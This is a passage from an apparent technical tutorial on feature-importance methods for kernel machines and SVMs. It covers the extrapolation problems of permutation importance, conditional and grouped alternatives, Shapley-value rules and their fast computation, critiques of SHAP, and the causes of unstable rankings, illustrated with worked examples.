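Having many features creates the opposite problem. With 100 standardised features and the default γ of 1/100, moving a case by two standard deviations in one feature gives a similarity of exp(−4/100) ≈ 0.96 between its old and new positions. Shuffling a single feature hardly moves a case relative to the support vectors, so off-data behaviour matters less, but the importance scores tend to be small and hard to distinguish from random variation between shuffles. Hinge loss and accuracy make this worse, because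 a case well beyond the margin can move some way towards it without changing either measure.

A factor of 0.96 can still have a large effect. Suppose positive support vectors contribute 10 to f and negative ones take away 9, leaving f = 1. If the shuffle lowers the first sum by 4% and raises the second by 4%, f falls to 9.6 − 9.36 = 0.24. One feature among 100 can therefore still stand out if shuffling it moves cases away from one class and towards the other.

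### Experiments on extrapolation

How far off-data predictions can distort a ranking is clearest in simulations with a known answer. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, generated a target from ten features that each ranged evenly from 0 to 1:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise.

They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases and repeated this 50 times. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the order of their coefficients for all three kinds of model. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked both above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is larger. The linear models still ranked the features correctly. For a linear model, the expected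 score is proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of the correlations, because the model's slope is the same outside the data as within it.

A smaller experiment showed how the forests went wrong. The target depended only on x₁, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a 0.9 correlation with x₁. Where there was data, the forest's predictions correctly changed only with x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree's prediction came from one end of the data or the other, depending on its splits, so the forest's predictions there also depended on x₂. Shuffling moved many cases into those corners and gave x₂ a positive score. The networks failed because their predictions in the empty corners varied widely from one training run to the next.

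None of these models was an SVM, so the size of the effect may differ for RBF machines. The cause is the same, because an RBF machine also returns a value in the empty corners of the input space. Its output there moves toward the bias term b, while the other models return values that are erratic or borrowed from nearby data.

Models with products of features can behave much worse. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with all pairwise products to house prices in Boston. It was their most accurate model, explaining about 92% of the variance on test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220, and shuffling the crime rate raised it by about 95. The variance of the prices is 84, so after either shuffle the model did worse than guessing the average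 price for every house. When Borgonovo and colleagues allowed only realistic combinations of values, the two importance scores fell to 0.72 and 0.65, and the tax rate and access to highways became the most important features. The random forest's scores hardly changed.

An SVM with a degree-2 polynomial kernel also computes a weighted sum of squares and pairwise products, so its predictions can become very large off the data in the same way. With an RBF kernel, no similarity exceeds 1, so f can never differ from b by more than the sum of the αᵢ. This limits the size of the off-data errors but also makes them harder to notice. A score of 220 is clearly a problem when the variance is 84, but the score of 0.5 in example B looks ordinary.

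Uncorrelated features can have this problem too. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, simulated two uncorrelated features as the sine and cosine of a random angle. Their values always lay on a circle, so shuffling either feature moved cases off the circle and inflated that feature's importance score. To measure extrapolation directly, Foote and Krizanc compute the average distance from each shuffled case to the training cases on which a random forest bases its prediction. They compare this with the distance after shuffling an added feature of pure noise. The test reliably flagged inflated scores when there were few features, but it lost power in simulations with up to 250 features because all distances became similar.

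A similar check for an RBF machine compares each case's largest similarity to any support vector before and after the shuffle. In example A this similarity stays at 1, while in example B it drops from 1 to 0.135 whenever x₁ and x₃ differ. With 100 features and γ = 1/100, this check would fail for the same reason as the check for forests.

Hooker and colleagues criticize the use of these scores to learn about the process behind the data, not their use in auditing one fixed model. In an audit of example B, the score of 0.5 correctly describes f_B, which does respond to x₁ when x₃ stays fixed. But an auditor who wants to know how the machine will err in use learns little from its errors on inputs that will never occur.

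### Drawing realistic values

Conditional permutation replaces a feature's value with one that fits the case's other features. In example B, x₃ determines x₁, so the only realistic replacement for x₁ is the value it already has. The loss does not change, and x₁ and x₃ both score 0. x₂ is independent of x₁ and x₃, so it keeps its score of 1.0. In example A, the features are independent, so both scores stay at 1.0.

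Conditional scores, like drop-and-retrain scores, show what a feature adds to the others. Hooker and colleagues prove that, for squared error and the best possible model, the two scores measure the same quantity up to a constant factor. Conditional scores are therefore also low for correlated features. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate a true conditional score of 0.167 for x₁ when it is independent of x₂, but only 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes this as a substantial underestimate of importance. The score underestimates how much the target changes with x₁, but not how much predictive accuracy would be lost without x₁.

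Ordinary and conditional permutation can produce opposite rankings. In another simulation by Foote and Krizanc, six of the eight features formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group, and the other two features were independent. Ordinary permutation ranked the independent features last, while conditional permutation ranked them first.

The cost of conditional permutation is a second model, one that predicts the feature from all the others. There are several ways to build it:

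- Sort the cases into bins with similar values of the other features and shuffle only within bins. With many other features, the bins have to be wide to contain enough cases, and shuffling within them can still produce unrealistic combinations.
- Predict the feature from the others by regression, shuffle the prediction errors and add them back. Some results may fall outside the feature's possible range.
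- Convert each feature to a normal distribution by rank before doing the regression, and convert the results back afterwards. Borgonovo and colleagues propose this method and prove that it reproduces the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal.

For land zoning in the Boston data, this last method gave a score of 0.72, while a second method by the same researchers gave 54. The second method uses knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones. Both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, so at least one of the scores must be far off.

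*Semi-knockoffs*, a 2026 paper on testing for conditional importance, cites a result that either a good conditional model or a good prediction model is enough to identify a feature that adds nothing. However, the usual t-test is not a valid test of whether a conditional score differs from zero, because the score's variance also vanishes when the feature adds nothing.

An analyst can also condition on only some of the other features. The *xplainfi* term for the result is relative feature importance. Its extremes are ordinary permutation, which conditions on none of the other features, and full conditional permutation, which conditions on all of them. In example B, x₁ scores 0.5 given x₂ alone but 0 given x₃ alone, so x₃ is the feature that makes x₁ redundant.

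### Shuffling related features together

Grouped permutation shuffles the values of several features as a block. If x₁ and x₃ in example B are shuffled together, every resulting case can occur. Half of the reassignments reverse the sign of f, so the pair scores 1.0, the same as x₂.

| Feature | Shuffled alone | Drawn to fit the other features | Shuffled with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ or x₂ | 1.0 | 1.0 | no copy |
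| B: x₂ | 1.0 | 1.0 | no copy |
| B: x₁ or x₃ | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

The grouped score is the only one of the three that gives the quantity behind x₁ and x₃ the same importance as x₂. It needs no additional model, and the definition by Fisher and colleagues already covers it, because the "feature" in their formula can be a set of features. But the analyst has to choose the groups, and the score doesn't show how to divide the importance among the features in a group. Permuting a group still breaks any relation between it and the features outside it.

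As with drop-and-retrain scores, group scores cannot be calculated from individual ones. If two features in a linear model both have variance 1 and a coefficient of 1, each scores 2 on its own under squared error. Together they score 4 if they are independent and 7.6 if their correlation is 0.9. In example A, interaction instead makes the pair's score lower than the sum, since x₁ and x₂ score 1.0 each and also 1.0 as a pair.

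### Retraining after the shuffle

The last way to avoid off-data predictions is to train a new machine on the shuffled data. Shuffling makes the feature useless to the new machine, so the rise in error shows how well the other features can make up for its loss. Such comparisons measure what Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance, as opposed to the reliance of one model.

Under scikit-learn's default, dropping one of three standardised features before retraining an RBF machine raises γ from 0.33 to 0.5, so the change in error reflects both the lost feature and the narrower kernel. Shuffling the feature instead keeps γ the same, but the shuffled column adds noise to the distances between points.

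Retraining requires one run per feature, or several if the analyst averages over shuffles or retunes C and γ each time. It can also change the ranking. When Hooker and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features with a random forest, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low after retraining, perhaps because season and other weather data carry much of the same information. An analyst who kept only the top features by ordinary permutation might have chosen temperature over the year feature, which ranked higher after retraining.

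Retraining on shuffled data can still make uninformative features seem important. Hooker and colleagues added noise features to the ten-feature problem, each with a correlation of 0.7 to one of the real features. The noise added no information about the target, so a test at the 5% level should have found it significant about 5% of the time. When they shuffled the noise features and retrained, the rate was often far higher, because shuffling also broke their correlations with the real features. When they instead drew values to fit the other features, the rate was close to 5%. They therefore regard drawing realistic values and then retraining as essentially the gold standard. This method requires a model of each feature as well as a new prediction model.

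A positive score does not show that a feature is associated with the target, even if the score is based only on realistic inputs. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that a suppressor can also have a positive score.

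## Shapley values for kernel machines

Unlike permutation scores, the Shapley values of individual features add up to a fixed total. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a prediction, analysts treat the features as the players and the machine's output as the proceeds.

### Averaging over every order

Suppose that the features of a case become known one at a time, and let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. A feature's contribution is the change in v when it becomes known, and this change can depend on the order. At the corner (1, 1) of example A, the expected output is 0 before any feature is known. It is still 0 when one feature is known, because the other could have either sign, and it rises to 1 when both are known. The feature that becomes known second therefore contributes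 1, and the first contributes 0. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders, which is 0.5 for both x₁ and x₂.

With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

**φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],**

where S runs over all sets of features that do not include j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of the d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

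Shapley proved that no other way of sharing meets all of these conditions:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that always change v by the same amount get equal values.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the two.

The Shapley conditions do not specify how to calculate the value function v for a set of features. A trained SVM gives v only for the full set. Training a separate machine for each set would give the remaining values, but 20 features have more than a million subsets. Most methods therefore keep the trained machine and use a rule to handle the missing features.

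### Three rules for a missing feature

The interventional rule draws the missing features from their overall distribution, whatever the values of the known ones, and averages the output. The observational rule draws them from the cases that share the known values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, use a third rule, which applies only to product kernels such as the RBF. It sets the kernel factor of each missing feature to 1, the number that leaves a product unchanged:

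v(S) = b + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ × (the product of the factors for the features in S).

Take example B at the point (1, 1, 1), where f_B = 1. All three rules give v = 0 when nothing is known, when one feature is known, and when only x₁ and its copy x₃ are known, because positive and negative terms cancel. All three give v = 1 when everything is known. They differ only when x₂ is known together with one of the copies, say x₁:

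- Under the interventional rule, x₃ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The output is 1 or 0, so v = 0.5.
- Under the observational rule, x₁ = 1 implies x₃ = 1, so v = 1.
- Under the neutral-factor rule, only the factors for x₁ and x₂ remain, and v = c(1 − e⁻²)² ≈ 0.88.

If s stands for this number, the formula gives x₂ a Shapley value of (1 + s)/3 and each copy (2 − s)/6.

| Rule for missing features | s | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (copy of x₁) |
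|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Observational | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Neutral factor | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Every row uses the same machine and the same case. The interventional values have the same proportions as the permutation scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The observational values do not match the conditional permutation scores of 0, 1.0 and 0, because x₁ still gets credit in the orders where it becomes known before its copy. Recording a quantity twice also lowers its total under the observational and neutral-factor rules. In example A, the quantity behind x₁ gets 0.50 under all three rules. In example B, its two copies together get 0.50 under the interventional rule, 0.33 under the observational rule and 0.37 under the neutral-factor rule.

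The interventional and observational rules agree in example A because its features are independent. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

Shapley values can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out when averaged over cases. A global ranking therefore needs the average absolute value, which is 0.5 for both features of example A.

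### Which rule is right

Chau and colleagues summarise a long dispute over the observational and interventional rules. Janzing and colleagues argued on causal grounds that the interventional rule is the correct way to represent a missing feature. Frye and colleagues objected that this rule ignores correlations between features and so evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the application, because interventional values are true to the model and observational values are true to the data.

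Suppose, for example, that an analyst applies a second machine, f_A, to the data of example B. It uses x₁ and x₂ and ignores x₃, but it gives the same output as f_B on every case that can occur. The observational values at (1, 1, 1) are therefore 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17 for both machines, so x₃ gets a positive score even for f_A, which never uses it. The null-player condition still holds, because knowing x₃ reveals x₁, which changes the expected output and therefore v.

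The interventional values of f_A are 0.50, 0.50 and 0, which correctly distinguish it from f_B. But the interventional values of f_B depend on its output at (1, 1, −1), an input that cannot occur. Interventional values are still the better choice for an auditor who needs to know whether a machine uses a forbidden feature, while an analyst who wants to know which measurements carry the information behind the predictions has more reason to use the observational rule.

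An experiment by Chau and colleagues supports choosing between interventional and observational Shapley values according to purpose. They trained models with a penalty that shrinks the Shapley values of one chosen feature. Their simulated target was a weighted sum of five features, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the last two features had a correlation of 0.9. Penalising the interventional values of x₅ made the model less sensitive to extra measurement noise in x₅, but somewhat less accurate on clean data. When they treated x₅ as a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, this penalty did not stop information about x₅ from entering through x₄. Penalising the observational values of x₅ also reduced the observational values of x₄.

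### KernelSHAP and its sampling error

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, estimates Shapley values for any model from its outputs alone. Its name is misleading here. The "kernel" is a weight in a regression and has no connection with kernel machines. To explain one case, the method takes these steps:

1. Choose a number of feature sets S.
2. For each S, fill in the missing features from a sample of background cases and average the outputs to estimate v(S).
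3. Fit a linear model in which v(S) is a constant plus one coefficient for each feature in S. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The fit in step 3 weights each set by

w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the values to add up correctly. If the regression includes every set, it returns the exact Shapley values. In example B, the other six sets all have a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

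With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ sets of features, so the method has to sample them. Even with sampling, it is slow for a kernel machine. With 500 sampled sets, 100 background cases and 500 support vectors, explaining a single prediction takes 25 million similarity computations.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured the error from sampling the sets. They trained support vector regression, the version of the SVM that predicts a number, on 1,000 cases with 10 to 50 independent features and a linear target. They then calculated the exact neutral-factor values, estimated them by regression on sampled sets, and added up the relative errors of all the features. With 10 features, 200 sets (about a fifth of the total) gave an error of about 0.005. With 50 features, the error was above 9 for 200 sets, still above 1 for 10,000, and about 0.05 for 100,000.

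An error of 9 spread over 50 features averages 18% per feature. Much of it may come from features with exact values near zero, where a small absolute error is a large relative one. An error of this size could easily reorder features of similar importance, but it would not necessarily hide a dominant one.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, made a similar comparison for Boolean circuits, whose exact Shapley values are feasible to compute. The feature ranking from the SHAP software almost never matched the ranking from the exact values.

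### RKHS-SHAP: averaging inside the kernel

A kernel machine allows a shortcut in the second step of KernelSHAP. Chau and colleagues call their method RKHS-SHAP, after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the formal name for a kernel's function space. For an RBF machine with n training cases, the interventional value function is

**v(S) = b + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ · k_S(xᵢ, x) · [(1/n) Σₘ k_R(xᵢ, xₘ)],**

where k_S is the product of the factors for the known features and k_R the product for the missing ones. The bracket is the average similarity between support vector i and the training cases on the missing features. It does not depend on the case being explained, so one calculation per set S serves every case. Behind the formula is the kernel mean embedding, which represents a whole distribution by the average position of its cases in the kernel space.

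When x₃ is missing in example B, the bracket in the formula is (1 + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 0.57 for every support vector. The interventional rule replaces the missing factor with this average, while the neutral-factor rule replaces it with 1. The interventional result is therefore 0.57 times the neutral-factor result of 0.88, or about 0.50.

For observational values, RKHS-SHAP replaces the equal weights 1/n with weights from a kernel regression on the known features, so training cases similar to x on those features count more. This avoids estimating a separate probability distribution for every set of features, but it requires solving a system of equations for each set.

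Chau and colleagues tested both versions on two features with a curved relationship. The first, x₁, was normally distributed with variance 10, and the second, x₂, was (x₁² − 10)/b plus noise of variance 1. The target was (x₁² − 10)/b + x₂. The interventional version matched KernelSHAP's accuracy exactly, because the two are mathematically equivalent, but ran much faster. The observational version came closer to the calculated true values than a competing method that assumes normal distributions, for all five values of b from 1 to 100.

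The observational comparison is flawed, however, because the formula for the true values takes the expected target given x₂ to be 2x₂, which ignores the noise in x₂. The formula is nearly right when b = 1, where noise is only 0.5% of the variance of x₂, but far off when b = 100, where noise is 98%. The result at b = 1 is therefore the most reliable evidence for the method.

Chau and colleagues also proved that two similar cases must get similar Shapley values. If the squared difference between the cases is at most δ in every feature, then for interventional values from an RBF machine

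|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)|² ≤ 4‖w‖²(1 − e^(−dγδ)).

The guarantee can be weak. In example A, where ‖w‖² ≈ 5.35, the bound allows a value to change by up to 0.46 when the input moves from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), but the actual change is 0.02. The bound also applies only to a fixed machine, so it does not cover changes due to retraining.

RKHS-SHAP still relies on KernelSHAP's regression in the third step. For breast-cancer data with 30 features, Chau and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the about one billion possible feature subsets. The method can also handle kernels that are not products, such as the polynomial kernel, but the analyst must then choose a kernel for each subset of features, and the estimates may be less accurate.

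### PKeX-Shapley: exact values from a product kernel

Mohammadi and colleagues avoid sampling altogether. Their method, PKeX-Shapley, uses the neutral-factor rule. Write zᵢⱼ for the kernel factor of feature j between support vector i and the case being explained. When feature j becomes known, it multiplies each similarity by zᵢⱼ, so its contribution factorises:

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ (zᵢⱼ − 1) × (the product of zᵢₘ over the features m in S).

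The factor zᵢⱼ − 1 is the same for every S. Collecting the sets by their size q gives

**φⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ (zᵢⱼ − 1) Σ_q μ(q) e_q, with μ(q) = q!(d − q − 1)!/d!**

Here e_q is an elementary symmetric polynomial, the sum of all products of q different factors for support vector i, leaving out the factor for feature j. For three factors u, v and w, for example, e₂ = uv + uw + vw.

In example B at (1, 1, 1), μ(0), μ(1) and μ(2) are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. To find the value of x₂, one can ignore the two support vectors with x₂ = 1, because their zᵢ₂ − 1 is zero. The other two are:

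- (1, −1, 1), with a negative label. Its factors for x₁ and x₃ are both 1, so e₀ = 1, e₁ = 2 and e₂ = 1, and the weighted sum is 1. Its term is −c(e⁻² − 1) × 1 ≈ 1.02.
- (−1, −1, −1), with a positive label. Its factors for x₁ and x₃ are both e⁻², so the weighted sum is (1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁴)/3 ≈ 0.38. Its term is c(e⁻² − 1) × 0.38 ≈ −0.39.

The total is 0.63, as in the table.

The sums can be computed without listing the products, whose number grows exponentially with d. When a factor z is added to a collection, the new e_q is the old e_q plus z times the old e_{q−1}. For one support vector, building up all the sums takes about d² steps. The Shapley value for feature j uses sums that leave out that feature's factor, and repeating the process for every j would take d³ steps. PKeX-Shapley instead builds one set of sums from the first feature forwards and another from the last feature backwards, then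 combines the parts on either side of j. Computing all d Shapley values of a case then takes on the order of d²n steps (O(d²n)). For 50 features and 1,000 support vectors, that is a few million steps, whereas direct enumeration would go through about 10¹⁵ sets of features.

The order of the arithmetic also affects accuracy. Faster methods for decision trees recover the sums by interpolation, which magnifies rounding errors when there are many features. Mohammadi and colleagues checked whether the Shapley values added up to the correct total. With 100 features, the error was about 50 million for one interpolation method and about 10⁻¹² for PKeX-Shapley. With 1,000 features, PKeX-Shapley was still this accurate and took 2.65 seconds per case.

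Another test measured whether the values identify the right features. Only 17 of 50 features affected the target, which was a polynomial of degree 5, a polynomial of degree 10 or an exponential function. For each of 100 test cases, the researchers counted how many of the 17 were among a method's top 17. Random guessing would find about a third of them. PKeX-Shapley matched or beat the other methods on all three targets and was about 15 times faster than sampling methods that used 500 sets. RKHS-SHAP and two of the other competitors recovered fewer features as the target became more complex. Unlike PKeX-Shapley, the competitors sampled the sets and estimated v from 100 background cases, so the test does not establish whether exact calculation or the neutral-factor rule explains the better recovery.

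The same calculation can rank features without a predictive model. Mohammadi and colleagues used it to divide the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion among the features. This criterion is a kernel measure of the dependence between the features and the target. On each of seven data sets, they trained a kernel model on the top 20% of features. Compared with a ranking by mutual information, a standard measure of association, their ranking gave better predictions on four data sets and worse ones on three. On one of those three, the average percentage error was 100% with their ranking and 20% with mutual information.

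### What a factor of 1 means

An RBF factor equals 1 only when two cases have the same value of a feature. Setting the factor for a missing feature to 1 therefore treats the case as matching every training case on that feature at once. In example B, x₃ would have to equal both 1 and −1. The resulting v(S) is neither the machine's output for any input nor an average of such outputs.

In return, the rule needs no background data and no model of how the features are related, and repeated calculations give identical answers. It also has a precedent, since kernel RFE removes features in the same way. Its score ΔJ for feature j equals

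½ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ [v(all features) − v(all except j)],

where v is calculated at each training case i. RFE thus uses only a feature's contribution when it becomes known last, while the Shapley value also includes its contributions at every earlier position.

The rule also changes the starting value. When no features are known, every factor is 1 and v = b + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ. SVM training requires Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0, so the starting value is b, and the Shapley values add up to f(x) − b. Under the interventional and observational rules, they add up to f(x) minus the average output.

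More seriously, the neutral-factor rule can give a noise feature a nonzero value. No RBF factor exceeds 1, so making a feature known can only lower the similarities or leave them unchanged. In example A with its added noise feature, v at (1, 1, 1) is 1.76 when x₁ and x₂ are known and falls to 1 when the noise feature is also known. The neutral-factor values are 0.63, 0.63 and −0.25, so the noise feature's value is 40% of a relevant feature's in absolute size. The interventional and observational rules both give 0.50, 0.50 and 0.

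Mohammadi and colleagues observed the same pattern when they divided the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel measure of how much two samples differ, among 20 variables. Ten variables had different distributions in the two samples. The other ten had the same distribution in both, yet their values were consistently negative instead of near zero. The researchers consider this intuitive because these variables lower the discrepancy. For feature ranking, though, a large absolute value under the neutral-factor rule is therefore not enough to show that a feature carries information.

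### Shapley values and the machine's behaviour near a case

A feature can have a positive Shapley value even where raising the feature would lower the output, though people often assume otherwise. In Example A, the output at the point (1.5, 1) is 0.97, and x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.48 under both the interventional and the neutral-factor rule. But the slope of f_A in x₁ is −0.38 there, so raising x₁ lowers the output. The Shapley value is positive because the output at x₁ = 1.5 is high compared with the starting value.

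Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including interventional Shapley values. Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) minus the average output over a reference distribution. Linearity requires that when f is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. This differs from Shapley's condition of the same name.

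For any two ways the output might vary with a feature near a case, such as rising and falling, the theorem states that no test based only on the scores can be guaranteed to distinguish them better than guessing. With a single feature, this is because completeness fixes the score at f(x) minus the average of f. Changing f far from x can shift that average by any amount, so the same score is compatible with any behaviour near x.

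The theorem assumes that the reference distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks with standard activation functions meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and the scores for linear models do reveal the direction of each effect.

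RBF machines do not strictly satisfy the second premise, since their decision functions are smooth. But they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the training data and the penalty C allow it, so they can come close to the counterexamples. Heavy regularisation limits how sharply f can bend and may rule many of these approximations out. The other two value functions fall outside the theorem, because observational values violate linearity by assigning nonzero values to features that may not affect f, and neutral-factor values add up to f(x) − b. Falling outside the theorem does not make either of them able to reveal slopes, as the point (1.5, 1) shows for the neutral-factor rule.

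Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see how often the problem arises in real models, which their worst-case theorem does not show. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 test cases per network, they moved each feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose on average and whether it changed much. SHAP predicted both little better than chance in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients did much better on the tabular data, but only sometimes. The experiments included no kernel machines.

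Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the question and evaluating the model directly. They calculate that, if the model's slope is limited, about 20,000 evaluations can detect with over 90% probability whether it responds to small changes in a group of ten features. For a single feature of an RBF machine, the gradient formula gives the local slope immediately, and a plot of f over the feature's range shows how the output changes farther from that point.

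The proof indicates that interventional Shapley values are uninformative about local behaviour because they satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey interpret the theorem differently, as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions at once, so that choosing a method means choosing which conditions to keep. A defender of Shapley values can fairly reply that they were designed to compare a prediction with a reference population, not to predict the effect of a small change. The theorem does not count against using them for that comparison.

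### Credit for features that a prediction does not need

Huang and Marques-Silva object to using Shapley values even to explain a single prediction. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. This differs from the strong and weak relevance of John and colleagues, which concern the data rather than a single prediction.

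One of their examples has three features that are each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the class equals x₂, and if x₁ = 0, the class equals x₃. For the case (1, 0, 1), the class is 0. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees this, and no smaller set does. Feature x₃ belongs to no minimal sufficient set, so it is irrelevant. Yet with all eight inputs equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.25 for x₁, −0.375 for x₂ and 0.125 for x₃. The value of x₃ comes from orders in which it becomes known before x₁, when x₁ could still be 0 and x₃ could still decide the class.

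In this example, the irrelevant feature has the smallest value, but Huang and Marques-Silva report that for other functions an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one, and a relevant feature can get a value of exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading rankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports similar problems in practical decision trees and decision diagrams. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that these problems arise because the formula averages over all sets of features, including some that should not count in an explanation.

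The calculations are sound, but the conclusion that Shapley values are inadequate depends on accepting this definition of relevance. Given that x₁ = 1, x₃ isn't needed to explain why the class is 0 in this case. But if the question is how learning x₃ would change the expected class before x₁ is known, x₃ should get a positive score, because it raises the chance of class 1 from 50% to 75%. The 2023 analysis by Huang and Marques-Silva also assumes binary features and equally likely inputs. With correlated features, the observational rule would give different values.

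Their measure of relevance depends only on the predicted class, but analysts usually calculate Shapley values for an SVM from its decision function. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) narrows this gap by extending the objection to models with numerical outputs. It counts a set of features as sufficient if fixing them keeps the output close to its current value. As a replacement for SHAP scores, Huang and Marques-Silva propose a score based on listing every minimal sufficient set. This score is exactly zero for irrelevant features, but they acknowledge that it will be difficult to compute for complex models.

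## Why rankings change when data or settings change

Two analysts can score the same features with the same method and still get different rankings. Any of four things may differ between their analyses:

- the sample of training cases
- the settings, such as C, γ and the scaling of the features
- the random draws behind the importance estimate, such as the shuffles in permutation importance
- the trained model, if several models predict about equally well.

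Extra shuffles reduce the error in an estimate but do not affect the other three sources of change in a ranking, so an analyst needs to know which source caused the change.

### One data set, one machine

SVM training is a convex problem, so every minimum is a global one. Burges and Crisp prove in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* that all optimal solutions of the standard soft-margin problem share the same w. Only b can vary, and only if every support vector has reached the cap αᵢ = C. If C is the same for all cases, b can vary only if there are also equal numbers of positive and negative support vectors. Neural network training, by contrast, starts from random weights and can end in different local minima, so training twice on the same data can produce two different networks.

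Example A meets these conditions at scikit-learn's default C of 1. All four αᵢ equal 1, and any b between about −0.25 and 0.25 is optimal. The midpoint, b = 0, gives the boundary found in the first section. The other values shift the boundary without changing any corner's predicted class.

When an SVM solution allows a range of values for b, the choice of b can also change an importance score. Burges and Crisp give an example with one feature and two cases, positive at x = 1 and negative at x = −1. With C = 0.1, the solution is w = 0.2 with any b from −0.8 to 0.8. At b = 0, the SVM classifies both cases correctly, and shuffling the feature lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on average. At b = 0.5, it classifies both cases as positive, so shuffling does not change accuracy, even though w is still 0.2. Such cases are rare, so with fixed data and settings, a random seed normally affects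 an SVM's ranking only through the importance estimate.

That estimate can still mislead. In example A, x₁ and x₂ have equal permutation scores, but an analyst who shuffles each feature once will get two different scores half the time. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured this kind of error separately from changes in the model. They trained one neural network on breast-cancer data with 30 features and ran KernelSHAP on it 20 times, each time with a different background sample. With 50 background cases, 11% of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, meaning that the less common order appeared in more than 10% of runs. With 200 background cases, 4% were unstable. Across 20 networks with different random starts, 87% of pairs were unstable.

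### Changing C or γ

The four-case example from the section on the margin shows that changing C alone can reverse a ranking. The positive cases are (0, 2) and (1, 0.8), and the negative cases are (0, −2) and (−1, −0.8). Only two cases have a non-zero value of feature 1, and each adds its αᵢ, which is at most C, to w₁, so w₁ cannot exceed 2C. For C between about 0.09 and 0.3, the solution is w = (2C, 0.5). For any larger C, it is the hard-margin solution, (0.6, 0.5). The feature with the larger weight changes from feature 2 to feature 1 as C rises past 0.25, although the machine classifies all four cases correctly at all these values of C.

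The width of an RBF kernel can have the same effect. In example B with an added noise feature, the ranking by slope at the training cases put the noise above x₁ and x₃ when γ was 0.5. With γ = 0.1, the noise comes last:

| Feature | Slope with γ = 0.5 | Slope with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| x₁ or its copy x₃ | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Noise feature | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The noise ranks above x₁ and x₃ whenever γ is greater than about 0.17. But the predicted class at every point is the sign of x₂(x₁ + x₃) for any γ, so an analyst cannot use accuracy to choose between these two machines.

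Analysts usually tune C and γ by cross-validation on random splits of the data. If several settings have nearly the same error, a different split can change which one is selected. The random seed can therefore change the feature ranking through tuning, though not through training.

### A new sample and two near-copies

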